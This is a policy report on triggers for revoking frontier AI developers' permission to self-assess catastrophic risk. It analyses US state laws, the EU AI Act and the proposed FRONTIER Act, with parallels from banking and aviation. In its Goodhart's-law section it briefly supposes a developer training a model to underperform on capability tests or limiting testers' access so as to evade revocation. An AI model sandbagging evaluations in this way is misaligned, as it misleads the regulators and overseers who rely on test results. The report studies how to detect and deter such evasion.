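# Triggers for revoking a frontier AI developer's permission to self-assess risk

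## What it means to let a developer assess its own risks, and to stop

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue or spending. Before releasing a model, a frontier developer tests it and judges how dangerous it is and whether the safeguards are good enough. This judgement is the developer's *self-assessment*. Legislators in the United States and Europe have based much of their oversight of catastrophic risk on these self-assessments.

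In this report, a regulator gives a developer *permission to self-assess* when it agrees to let the developer's duties depend on the developer's own risk assessment. The permission is conditional, and the regulator can withdraw it, which is called *revocation*. A *trigger* is a defined event or finding that leads the regulator to revoke the permission or consider doing so. People who agree that some trigger should exist still disagree about how precisely a law can define it and how much discretion the regulator should have once it occurs.

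### What a self-assessment contains

A self-assessment starts from threat models, which describe how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. One might describe a person with some laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen but keeps failing at steps that textbooks leave out. Capability tests then measure whether the AI model can help with those steps. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. If testers make too little effort, a model may fail a test it could otherwise pass.

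Safeguard tests measure how well the precautions work. Testers try to get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, to get requests past the filters that screen them, or to break the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer then judges how much risk remains and decides whether to release the model.

Risk assessment continues after a model's release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, has sections on monitoring models on the market, independent external assessors and updating a model's risk report. Assessment also begins well before release, because companies first use their best models internally, often for weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that developers must now write separate reports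 for that period on their safeguards and any residual risks.

Every step of a risk assessment involves a choice, and the developer usually makes it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes the voluntary commitments that came before the current laws because the companies define what safety means, evaluate whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results.

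### Why regulators rely on it

The developer has the model, the staff who built it and the records of how people use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that the gap in knowledge between developers and outsiders is widest for models that a company uses only internally. Without the user reports, independent research and press coverage that follow a public release, governments cannot reliably find out which systems exist, what they can do, or whether employees follow the stated precautions. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

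Governments could narrow the gap by hiring. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls for enough evaluation skill inside government to audit the companies, but it assumes that much of the most advanced testing will always happen within them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the think tank CSIS. The agreements are voluntary. US states have passed most of the American law on the subject but have far less regulatory capacity. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, estimates that Illinois at its best has a small fraction of the capacity for complex interstate regulation that the federal government has at its worst.

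Regulators rely on developers to assess their own risks at least as much for lack of alternatives as out of confidence in them. This also makes it difficult to stop, because a regulator that no longer accepts a developer's judgement has to get one from somewhere else.

### How far present law relies on it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they handle catastrophic risk. Broadly, this is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious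 injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

The developer chooses the capability thresholds in its framework, assesses the model against them, and applies mitigations based on the results. It reviews the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy. It publishes summaries when it releases the model, and it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries about internal use, by default every three months. No official approves the thresholds, the tests or the conclusion. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly and reasonably underestimates its model's risk does not violate that prohibition.

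A document with little detail can also satisfy the law. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its practices only in cursory and general terms. Bullock believes that the framework complies with SB 53 and that California has no realistic way to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors provide.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose wording is somewhat more demanding, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules. The attorney general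 can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer fails to comply with its own framework. But the developer still writes the framework. Kwon and Casper point out that both states receive summaries of risk rather than the underlying test data, and that neither law provides for independent verification.

Illinois has gone further, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit and framework duties begin on January 1, 2028. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially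 complied with the law's requirements. The audit therefore checks whether the developer did what it said it would do, and a developer with badly chosen thresholds could still pass. Third-party requirements were contentious in California and New York, where legislators included them in earlier drafts and then took them out, as CSIS recounts.

The European Union's AI Act makes the company that provides a model responsible for assessing its risks. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The testing can be internal or external, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, and its safety chapter, *Code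 of Practice for GPAI* (2025), treats evaluation as work that continues throughout a model's life.

The Code requires more outside scrutiny than California or New York does. Signatories must bring in third-party evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. But much still depends on the provider's judgment. Kwon and Casper observe that a provider must do a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, and that the provider decides which changes are material.

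Of the four regimes, the EU's is best equipped to discover that a self-assessment was wrong. Article 91 of the AI Act (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024) lets the European Commission demand the provider's documentation and further information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself. Its enforcement powers over the most advanced models began on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

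### No regime yet grants a revocable permission

All of these laws require every covered developer to assess its own risks. None contains a formal permission to self-assess that an official grants and can revoke.

The European Code comes closest to a permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signing it brings a lighter administrative burden and more trust from regulators, who will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Article 55 of the Act is narrower. It lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears, but only the standard gives a legal presumption of conformity. Providers who follow neither must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Signatories therefore have a real advantage, which a regulator could in principle threaten to remove. But developers get it by signing,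 without individual approval, and the Act has no procedure for withdrawing it from one company whose assessments have proved poor.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contact details, not risk. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, and the section gives the state no power to refuse or cancel a filing because a developer's testing is bad. Illinois has a similar requirement.

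Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for the state's own, and must "revoke" the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. Revocation affects every developer using the substitute, regardless of its conduct.

Politics explains part of the gap. CSIS finds that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Leading developers were already doing most of what these laws require, voluntarily and without needing anyone's permission.

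### The banking origin

The idea of a permission that a supervisor can revoke comes from banking. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and they need more of it for riskier assets. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, began to let banks calculate the capital they needed against trading losses with their own statistical models, provided that their supervisors approved the models. Its 2004 accord, Basel II, extended the idea to loans. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) explains that the Committee has no direct power over banks and that national and regional supervisors, such as the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, apply its standards. A supervisor that loses confidence in a bank's model can withdraw its approval, and the bank must then use a standard formula, which often requires more capital. Supervisors can use withdrawal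 as a threat because banks want to keep the permission, and they can carry it out because the formula can replace the bank's model. AI regulators have no equivalent formula for the chance that an AI model helps someone build a weapon, so an AI version of the arrangement would have to specify a substitute, such as testing by the government or an outside body, or a rule that treats the model as dangerous until someone shows otherwise.

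### Blocking, penalising and ceasing to rely

Debates about AI enforcement often run together three acts that a regulator can perform separately.

Blocking a model stops its release or use. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw all public access, with no due process. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission a more orderly power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

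Penalties such as New York's fines punish a developer for a breach, but once the developer has paid, the regulator reads its assessments as before. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, likewise separates emergency orders against models from civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

Once a developer loses permission to assess its own risks, its conclusion that the risk is acceptable no longer determines what it must do before its next release. This can happen even if the developer has broken no law, and its current model may stay on the market.

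A regulator may have good reason to block a model, stop relying on its developer's risk assessments, or fine the developer without having good reason to do the other two. Suppose a developer accurately reports that its new model would give serious help to a bioterrorist and that no available safeguard would prevent this. The regulator has good reason to block the model, but if anything it has more reason than before to believe the developer's next report. Now suppose a developer's capability tests turn out to have been worthless, though the model has so far done no harm. The regulator has a strong case for no longer relying on the tests. It has a weaker case for withdrawing the model, although it now knows less about the model than it had thought. A developer that files an honest report two weeks late probably deserves only a fine.

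Each act therefore requires different evidence. Blocking depends on danger, a penalty depends on fault, and revocation depends on whether the developer's assessments are reliable. Even an alarming event supports revocation only to the extent that it bears on the reliability of those assessments.

### Objectivity and automaticity

A trigger is *objective* if competent observers, given the same facts, would agree on whether it has occurred. It is *automatic* if its consequence follows without a further decision by the regulator. The two properties vary independently, as these invented examples show.

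| | Revocation follows automatically | The regulator chooses whether to revoke |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective trigger** | A developer releases a model without filing a risk assessment, and its permission ends that day. | Thieves copy a model's weights. The regulator opens a review and may revoke. |
| **Trigger that requires judgement** | An expert panel finds a developer's tests "seriously inadequate", and the law ends the permission at once. | The regulator concludes that commercial pressure has distorted a developer's safety decisions, and may revoke after a hearing. |

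Both properties come in degrees. For instance, a *rebuttable presumption* falls somewhere between the columns, because the consequence follows unless the developer shows that it should not.

If a trigger requires judgement, making its consequence automatic moves the discretion to whoever makes the finding. Under California's rule on federal substitutes, for example, the state office must revoke a designation once the federal rule is no longer "substantially equivalent" to the state's or stricter, but somebody has to decide what counts as substantially equivalent. In the table's lower-left example, the panel would know that a single adjective would end the permission, so it might choose a milder one.

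An objective trigger has its own weaknesses. Anyone can verify that a developer missed a filing, but a missed filing is weak evidence about the quality of the developer's tests. The adequacy of the developer's elicitation matters a great deal, but experts can disagree about it. The definition also assumes that observers have the facts, but even when a question is objective, such as whether someone has copied a model's weights, the developer may be the only one who knows the answer.

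Four kinds of event are the main candidates for triggers. The first is a *post-release finding*, which is evidence obtained after a model's release that contradicts a conclusion of the developer's assessment, such as a dangerous capability that the tests missed or a safeguard that fails in use. The second is a *critical safety incident*, the term several US laws and bills use for events such as theft of model weights or loss of control of a model. The third is an audit finding from outside reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines their role as evaluating a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards and verifying its safety claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The fourth is a defect in the assessment method, as when a developer changes its tests between models without explanation, or when competent outsiders repeat a test and cannot reproduce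 the result.

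## The case for fixed triggers with automatic consequences

A law could name any of these four events as a trigger and still leave the regulator free to do nothing when one occurs. Supporters of fixed triggers would remove that freedom by making triggers as objective as possible and revocation automatic. Their case depends more on how they expect regulators to behave than on their opinion of developers.

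### The temptation to wait

*Forbearance* is a regulator's choice not to use a power against a firm that has given it grounds to. A regulator that revoked a large developer's permission would face problems immediately. The developer's next release would stall, and its investors would lose money. The regulator would have to replace the developer's assessments and explain why it had accepted them until then. Waiting, by contrast, only somewhat raises the chance of a disaster that probably will not happen this year. An official can therefore choose to wait every month, for reasons that look sensible each time, and never revoke the permission. US supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the 1980s, and Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls.

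Events at the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 give some idea of the pressure a regulator might face. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to do so. Nvidia's directors could have refused, but an official serving in the same administration would find it harder to do so.

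### Why developers may not believe a threat

Forbearance does further damage if developers expect it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the best choice left. Everyone can see this in advance, so they build. The government's plan is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it is the best plan beforehand but not when the time comes to carry it out. Even a government that is neither weak nor foolish will have this problem if it chooses what is best at each moment.

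Automatic revocation can give a developer a financial reason to test properly. Suppose, with invented figures, that thoroughly eliciting a model's capabilities before release costs $20 million, that a developer that skimps has a one-in-four chance of being caught, and that losing its permission to self-assess would cost it $200 million in delays. If discovery always leads to revocation, skimping carries an expected loss of $50 million, so the developer does better to test properly. If the developer thinks the regulator would revoke only one time in three, the expected loss falls to about $17 million, and skimping is cheaper than testing.

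In general, the developer tests properly when *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*, where *c* is the cost of proper testing, *p* the chance of discovery, *q* the chance that discovery leads to revocation, and *L* the developer's loss from revocation. A regulator with discretion can promise a high *q*, but the developer will consider what the regulator would want to do after the discovery. A statute that compels revocation raises *q* directly. If the statute works, developers test properly and the regulator rarely has to revoke, so society rarely suffers the harm from revocation that made the regulator's threat hard to believe.

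A regulator that supervised hundreds of firms could earn a reputation for enforcement by revoking a few permissions early. With only a handful of frontier developers, it has few chances to do so, which makes a rule requiring revocation more useful. But such a rule does not raise the chance of discovery, *p*, and may lower it, because a developer that is certain to lose its permission if caught has more reason to hide the evidence. In the example, if *p* falls to one in twelve, the developer gains by skimping even when discovery always leads to revocation. The argument for automatic revocation is therefore strongest for events that a developer cannot easily conceal.

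### Rivals and political favour

A fixed trigger also treats competitors alike. If two developers release models without filing an assessment, both lose their permission, whatever the regulator thinks of their executives. Under a discretionary system, a developer that loses its permission will ask why its rival kept its own, and the regulator may be unable to justify the difference.

Relations between the AI industry and the US government give this argument some force. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump on September 29, 2026, after he had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month. Export licensing is a closer parallel, because officials decide case by case. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.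 Lau and colleagues write that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with the president. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, has promised to investigate the Commerce Department for "corrupt abuse of power". The allegation is unproven, but when access to the president appears to matter so much, even a regulator that acts fairly will struggle to convince a losing developer that its decision was fair.

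Officials with discretion can be too harsh as well as too lenient. Bullock complained that Anthropic received no due process when the government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026. A fixed trigger would protect developers that are out of favour as well as restrain those in favour. Lobbyists could still influence the trigger's wording, but under ordinary federal procedure they would have to do so while the agency takes public comments on its published proposal, before anyone knows which company the rule will apply to first.

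### Speed

When revocation requires an inquiry, the developer usually keeps its permission until the inquiry ends. Even a brisk procedure can take weeks. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed outside verifiers would review the largest developers. A verifier that decides its earlier favourable finding no longer holds would have seven days to report this, the developer would have another seven to describe its response, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on that response. The government would have the initial report after a week, but it could not weigh both sides until it had the full file after about four weeks. A contested inquiry could easily outlast the period in which a developer uses a new model only internally.

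Under an automatic trigger, the developer loses its permission before the inquiry, which then decides whether to restore it. Delay therefore hurts the developer, which holds most of the evidence and can speed up the inquiry by producing it.

The fast pace of AI is a better argument for quick consequences than for precisely defined triggers. Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. By August 24, an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face had prompted one of the bill's cosponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, to seek new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If a bill can need additions within a month, a detailed list of triggers could miss the most important events a year or two after it becomes law.

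### When it pays to settle the content of a rule in advance

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow offers a way to decide how much detail to fix beforehand. He distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, they leave much of the content for a judge or official to decide afterwards.

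A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the problem first. A standard takes more work to apply, because each person has to predict what an official will decide, and the official then has to decide it. Kaplow concludes that the advance work is worthwhile when many people face the same kind of decision, since lawmakers do it once and everyone benefits. When situations are rare and differ from one another, it takes less work to wait and settle the law only for the cases that arise. He also warns against assuming that rules must be simple. Lawmakers can make a rule as detailed as they are willing to, which can reduce the problem critics often raise, that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct.

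Fixed rules can be worth writing for frontier AI, even with few developers and perhaps one revocation every several years, because they also guide decisions that never reach a regulator. Developers repeatedly decide what test records to keep, when to report a change of method, and how soon to disclose a problem. A regulator can settle these matters in advance, and a developer that knows the answer is more likely to comply. Clarity is especially important here because a wrong guess about a vague standard could contribute to a catastrophe. Rules are less suited to judging whether testers tried hard enough to elicit a new capability from a new kind of model, because the answer varies from model to model and experts will know more when the case arises than when the legislature votes.

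Kaplow's analysis bears on how objective a trigger should be, while forbearance and time inconsistency bear on how automatic its consequences should be. A legislature can accept the argument for automatic consequences and still leave much of the trigger's content to be decided later, as the FRONTIER Act does.

### The FRONTIER Act's compulsory findings

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Its strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body licensed to judge whether the developer's risk mitigation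 is adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences.

The bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Subramanyam had pushed for committee amendment and a vote in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, though Lau and colleagues think it is still unclear what form any AI legislation would take.

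Section 3(c)(2)(C) is the closest statutory text to a fixed trigger for revoking trust in a risk assessor. It directs the Under Secretary to write regulations listing findings that "require" revocation of a verifier's licence. It names six that the regulations must include, and the Under Secretary could add others. The table pairs each of the six with a possible counterpart for a developer permitted to self-assess.

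| Finding about a verifier | Counterpart for a developer | What somebody must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Its plan for assessing developers is materially misleading or inaccurate. | Its account of its tests and safeguards is materially misleading or inaccurate. | Records can prove an error. Its importance is a matter of judgement. |
| It departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work. | It departs from its own framework so far that its assessments are no longer dependable. | Test logs can prove the departure but not how much it matters. |
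| A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry. | A reorganisation puts its risk assessors under managers who want an early release. | The reorganisation is a fact. Its effect on the assessors is disputable. |
| Models that it verified prove inadequately mitigated. | A model that it judged safe enough proves inadequately mitigated. | Nearly everything, including how much risk is acceptable. |
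| New technology makes its methods obsolete. | Its tests no longer measure what its newest models can do. | Experts may disagree about when a test becomes obsolete. |
| It fails to comply with its duties under section 5 of the bill. | It misses a filing, destroys records or refuses an auditor access. | Very little, if the duty is specific. |

A verifier could lose its licence over a misleading plan even if the mistake was honest, because the finding does not depend on intent. But the bill prohibits developers only from "knowingly" making inaccurate statements in their transparency reports, and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The standard for verifiers suits revocation better, since an honest but badly mistaken assessor is still unreliable.

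A developer's departure from its own framework is a useful trigger only if the framework makes specific commitments. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of a verifier's plan adequate before granting a licence, but nobody would approve each developer's framework in advance. The framework would only have to meet minimum requirements, so a developer could lower its risk of setting off the trigger by promising little.

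Independence transfers least well, because a developer assessing its own model cannot be independent of the AI industry in the way a verifier can. At best, a regulator can protect the developer's assessors from the rest of the company.

The fourth finding is the most important of the six and the hardest to establish because it concerns results. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. No test measures either the benefits or the risk, so two competent officials could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether the finding applies.

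This finding also has an exception, which works as a rebuttable presumption. The verifier keeps its licence if it shows that it identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure resulted from the developer ignoring those recommendations and not from any deficiency in the verifier's work. Read literally, the exception is narrow. Suppose a verifier approves a model using the best methods available, and researchers later discover a new way around the model's safeguards. The verifier reports this within seven days, and the developer fixes the problem immediately. If the model's mitigation was inadequate before the fix, the verifier cannot use the exception, because the developer did not ignore its advice.

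The same exception would make little sense for a developer. A company that found a flaw, worked out how to fix it and released the model unchanged would have shown that its assessors were competent and that its managers disregarded them. A better exception would protect a developer that discovers an error in its own assessment, reports it within days and corrects it. Without it, compulsory revocation would give developers a reason not to look for their mistakes.

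The sixth finding is the most objective because many of the duties have dates. A verifier must submit an assessment at least every six months and, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the drafters left out the word "materially" here, so on a literal reading a verifier would lose its licence for missing a deadline by one day. A legislature that copied this clause for developers would need to limit it to serious or repeated breaches, which would again require judgement.

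Compulsory revocation is also easier to justify for verifiers than for developers. Section 5 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers but none for verifiers, and it protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Losing the licence is therefore a verifier's main penalty for poor work. If several verifiers are operating, a developer can replace one that loses its licence, so the regulator does not have to find a substitute.

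Even for verifiers, the bill removes less discretion than the word "require" suggests. Revocation becomes compulsory only after the Under Secretary makes a finding. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, describes revocation as a "power" of the government, which is wrong about what follows a finding but close to how the provision might work in practice. The provision sets no deadline for considering a finding, and the bill's expert panels would only advise. An Under Secretary who wanted to avoid revoking a licence could call an error immaterial, conclude that a model's benefits still outweighed its risks, or never reach a conclusion.

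## The case for leaving revocation to the regulator's judgement

The FRONTIER Act was meant to compel revocation, but it still leaves the decisive questions to an official. Supporters of regulatory judgement think no drafter could have avoided this. They think the law should openly give the official the decision, because no single event settles whether a developer's assessments are reliable.

### Failures that nobody has listed

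A list of triggers reflects what its drafters were worried about when they wrote it. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that risk increasingly comes from systems of interacting models, which share memory, use tools and pass permissions to one another, while current laws largely attach duties to individual models. A developer could test each of its models properly and still overlook what they can do together. If the law defined every trigger in terms of a single model, that oversight would not meet any of them.

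A regulator with a closed list could not act on a failure missing from it, however bad the failure was. The Under Secretary could add findings to the FRONTIER Act's list for verifiers, but each addition would have to go through public comment and would probably come only after the first failure of its kind. A drafter could instead add a catch-all clause covering any other event that casts serious doubt on a developer's assessments, but that would bring back the discretion the list was meant to remove. This argument is a good reason not to make a list exhaustive, but a weaker reason to have no list at all, because some failures are easy to foresee.

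### Thresholds as targets

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually stated more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

De Mooy describes how the training-compute thresholds in AI laws can miss capable models. A developer can arrange its training to stay just below a threshold. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation, and fine-tuning after the main training run can change a model's capabilities with little extra computation. De Mooy therefore calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk".

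A revocation trigger would give developers a stronger reason to optimize for whatever it measures. Suppose a law revokes a developer's permission whenever outside testers score its model more than ten points higher on a test of dangerous biology than the developer had reported. The developer could respond by testing more thoroughly, as the legislature hoped. It could also train the model to do badly on questions that resemble the test, or restrict the outside testers' access so that they cannot bring out the model's full ability. Either of these would keep the gap under ten points and leave the regulator knowing less. A regulator with discretion could treat either as a reason to revoke.

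Goodhart's law is less of a problem when the trigger for revocation is a breached duty than when it is an indicator. If a developer files its assessment on time only to keep its permission, the deadline has still served its purpose. Developers will also adapt to a regulator's discretion, by learning what impresses an official and writing their reports accordingly, but the official can start looking at something else without waiting for a new law.

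### Carelessness and candour

Suppose two developers each release a model that turns out to help with cyberattacks in a way their assessments had ruled out. One discovers this through its own continued testing, tells the regulator within two days and explains which assumption was wrong. The other learns of it from a journalist, months after its managers dismissed a warning about it from their staff. Both developers would lose permission to self-assess under a rule that revoked it whenever such a finding emerged after release, even though the first has given the regulator some reason to trust its next assessment.

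An exception for developers that promptly report their own errors would protect a candid company, but it could also protect one that reports only because it has learned that a journalist is about to publish. Somebody has to find out what the company knew, when it knew, and how it treated the employees who raised the problem to tell candour from damage control. A statute can require the regulator to consider these things, but it can hardly set in advance how much each should count.

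### Rules that governments suspend

A fixed rule will sometimes require a revocation that nobody in government wants. The triggering event may be trivial, or the developer may supply models that hospitals and the armed forces depend on. Officials will then look for a way to avoid revoking the permission, and if they find one, every developer will learn that the rule does not apply to important companies.

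The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact had this problem. It was meant to keep member states' budget deficits below 3 percent of national output. When France and Germany repeatedly exceeded the limit, finance ministers decided in November 2003 to suspend the procedure against them instead of moving closer to sanctions. Governments loosened the Pact in 2005.

Supporters of automatic triggers can fairly reply that the Pact failed because ministers had to vote on each step, and that an automatic rule would have taken effect without a vote. But a legislature can suspend an automatic rule, and it may do so quickly if the first company affected is one of the largest. The risk of suspension is greatest for rules that are likely to misfire. A rule limited to serious and unmistakable events would embarrass the government less often.

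### Aviation: any time, any reason

US aviation law gives the regulator about as much discretion over revoking delegated authority as a statute can. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and pilots, and it relies on private individuals and companies for much of the work. Section 44702(d) of title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Issuance of certificates*) lets the FAA's Administrator delegate to a qualified private person the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and even the power to issue it. The Administrator may rescind a delegation "at any time for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate". The provision lists no grounds and requires no finding, notice or hearing.

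Congress wrote almost the same words in 1950 for an agency that could not do the work alone. *Amended Class Action Complaint* (Lasky, Puglia and Matlach, 2026) quotes a 1948 government report that admitted the agency could never expect to hire enough staff to keep up with the industry. AI regulators rely on developers for a similar reason. An agency that has to share its authority has good reason to want the power to take it back without having to argue its case.

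Courts have taken the wording literally. Geoffrey Orlandi was a private examiner who gave pilots their practical tests on the FAA's behalf. He collected nonrefundable fees before checking whether applicants were eligible, and he kept about $800 from one whose logged flight experience turned out to be insufficient. The FAA rescinded his authority, citing the fees and his "argumentative and unreceptive" manner during several hours of phone calls. In *Orlandi v. Nolen* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether these reasons were good enough. It could check only whether the FAA had followed its own procedures, and it would send a case back only if the agency had fallen substantially short of them in a way that harmed the examiner. The Ninth Circuit's *Adams v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1993) likewise treated the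 FAA's decision as one the law leaves to the agency.

Orlandi's case shows why a regulator might want this power. An examiner who will not accept correction is likely to repeat his mistakes, and a list of objective triggers would probably leave out his attitude. But an agency could use the same ground to remove an examiner merely for disagreeing with it. The court also rejected Orlandi's complaint that his supervisors should have warned him about the fees, reasoning that the FAA could not rescind "at any time" if it first had to let him correct his conduct.

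Lasky, Puglia and Matlach are former designees, the FAA's term for private individuals who hold its delegations. In their class action, they allege that the agency terminated them without due process. They also allege that changes since 2021 replaced designees' right of appeal with a chance to respond, leaving courts without a proper record to review.

Aviation differs from frontier AI in that the FAA can do a delegate's work itself. It did so when it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some of its aircraft. It has since returned that power to Boeing (FAA, 2026). An AI regulator that could not replace a developer's assessments with its own would gain less from an unlimited right to reject them.

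Congress later restricted the FAA's discretion to delegate safety findings, but left its discretion to rescind a delegation unchanged. Since December 2020, except for routine tasks, the agency has had to review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature of a large airliner before it delegates a finding that the feature complies with safety standards.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

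A legislature can leave a decision to an official's judgement and still control how the official makes it. For example, Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The section would not require the Secretary to act, so it does not address forbearance, where a regulator chooses not to use its powers.

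The finding must be in writing and include its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant methods, a technical assessment must apply them. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but can reject the advice.

The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large losses, and an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away.

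The process begins with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue based on a preliminary determination, before completing the written finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the risk is too urgent, but must explain why in writing. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

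A final order can follow only while the provisional order is in force, and only after the Secretary has made the written finding and decided any request for a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Every order must state the conditions under which the Secretary will rescind it. The Secretary must rescind the order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed. The developer can apply to have the order rescinded and must get an answer within 14 days.

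A developer that wants to contest a provisional order has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it. But the decision stays within the department, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

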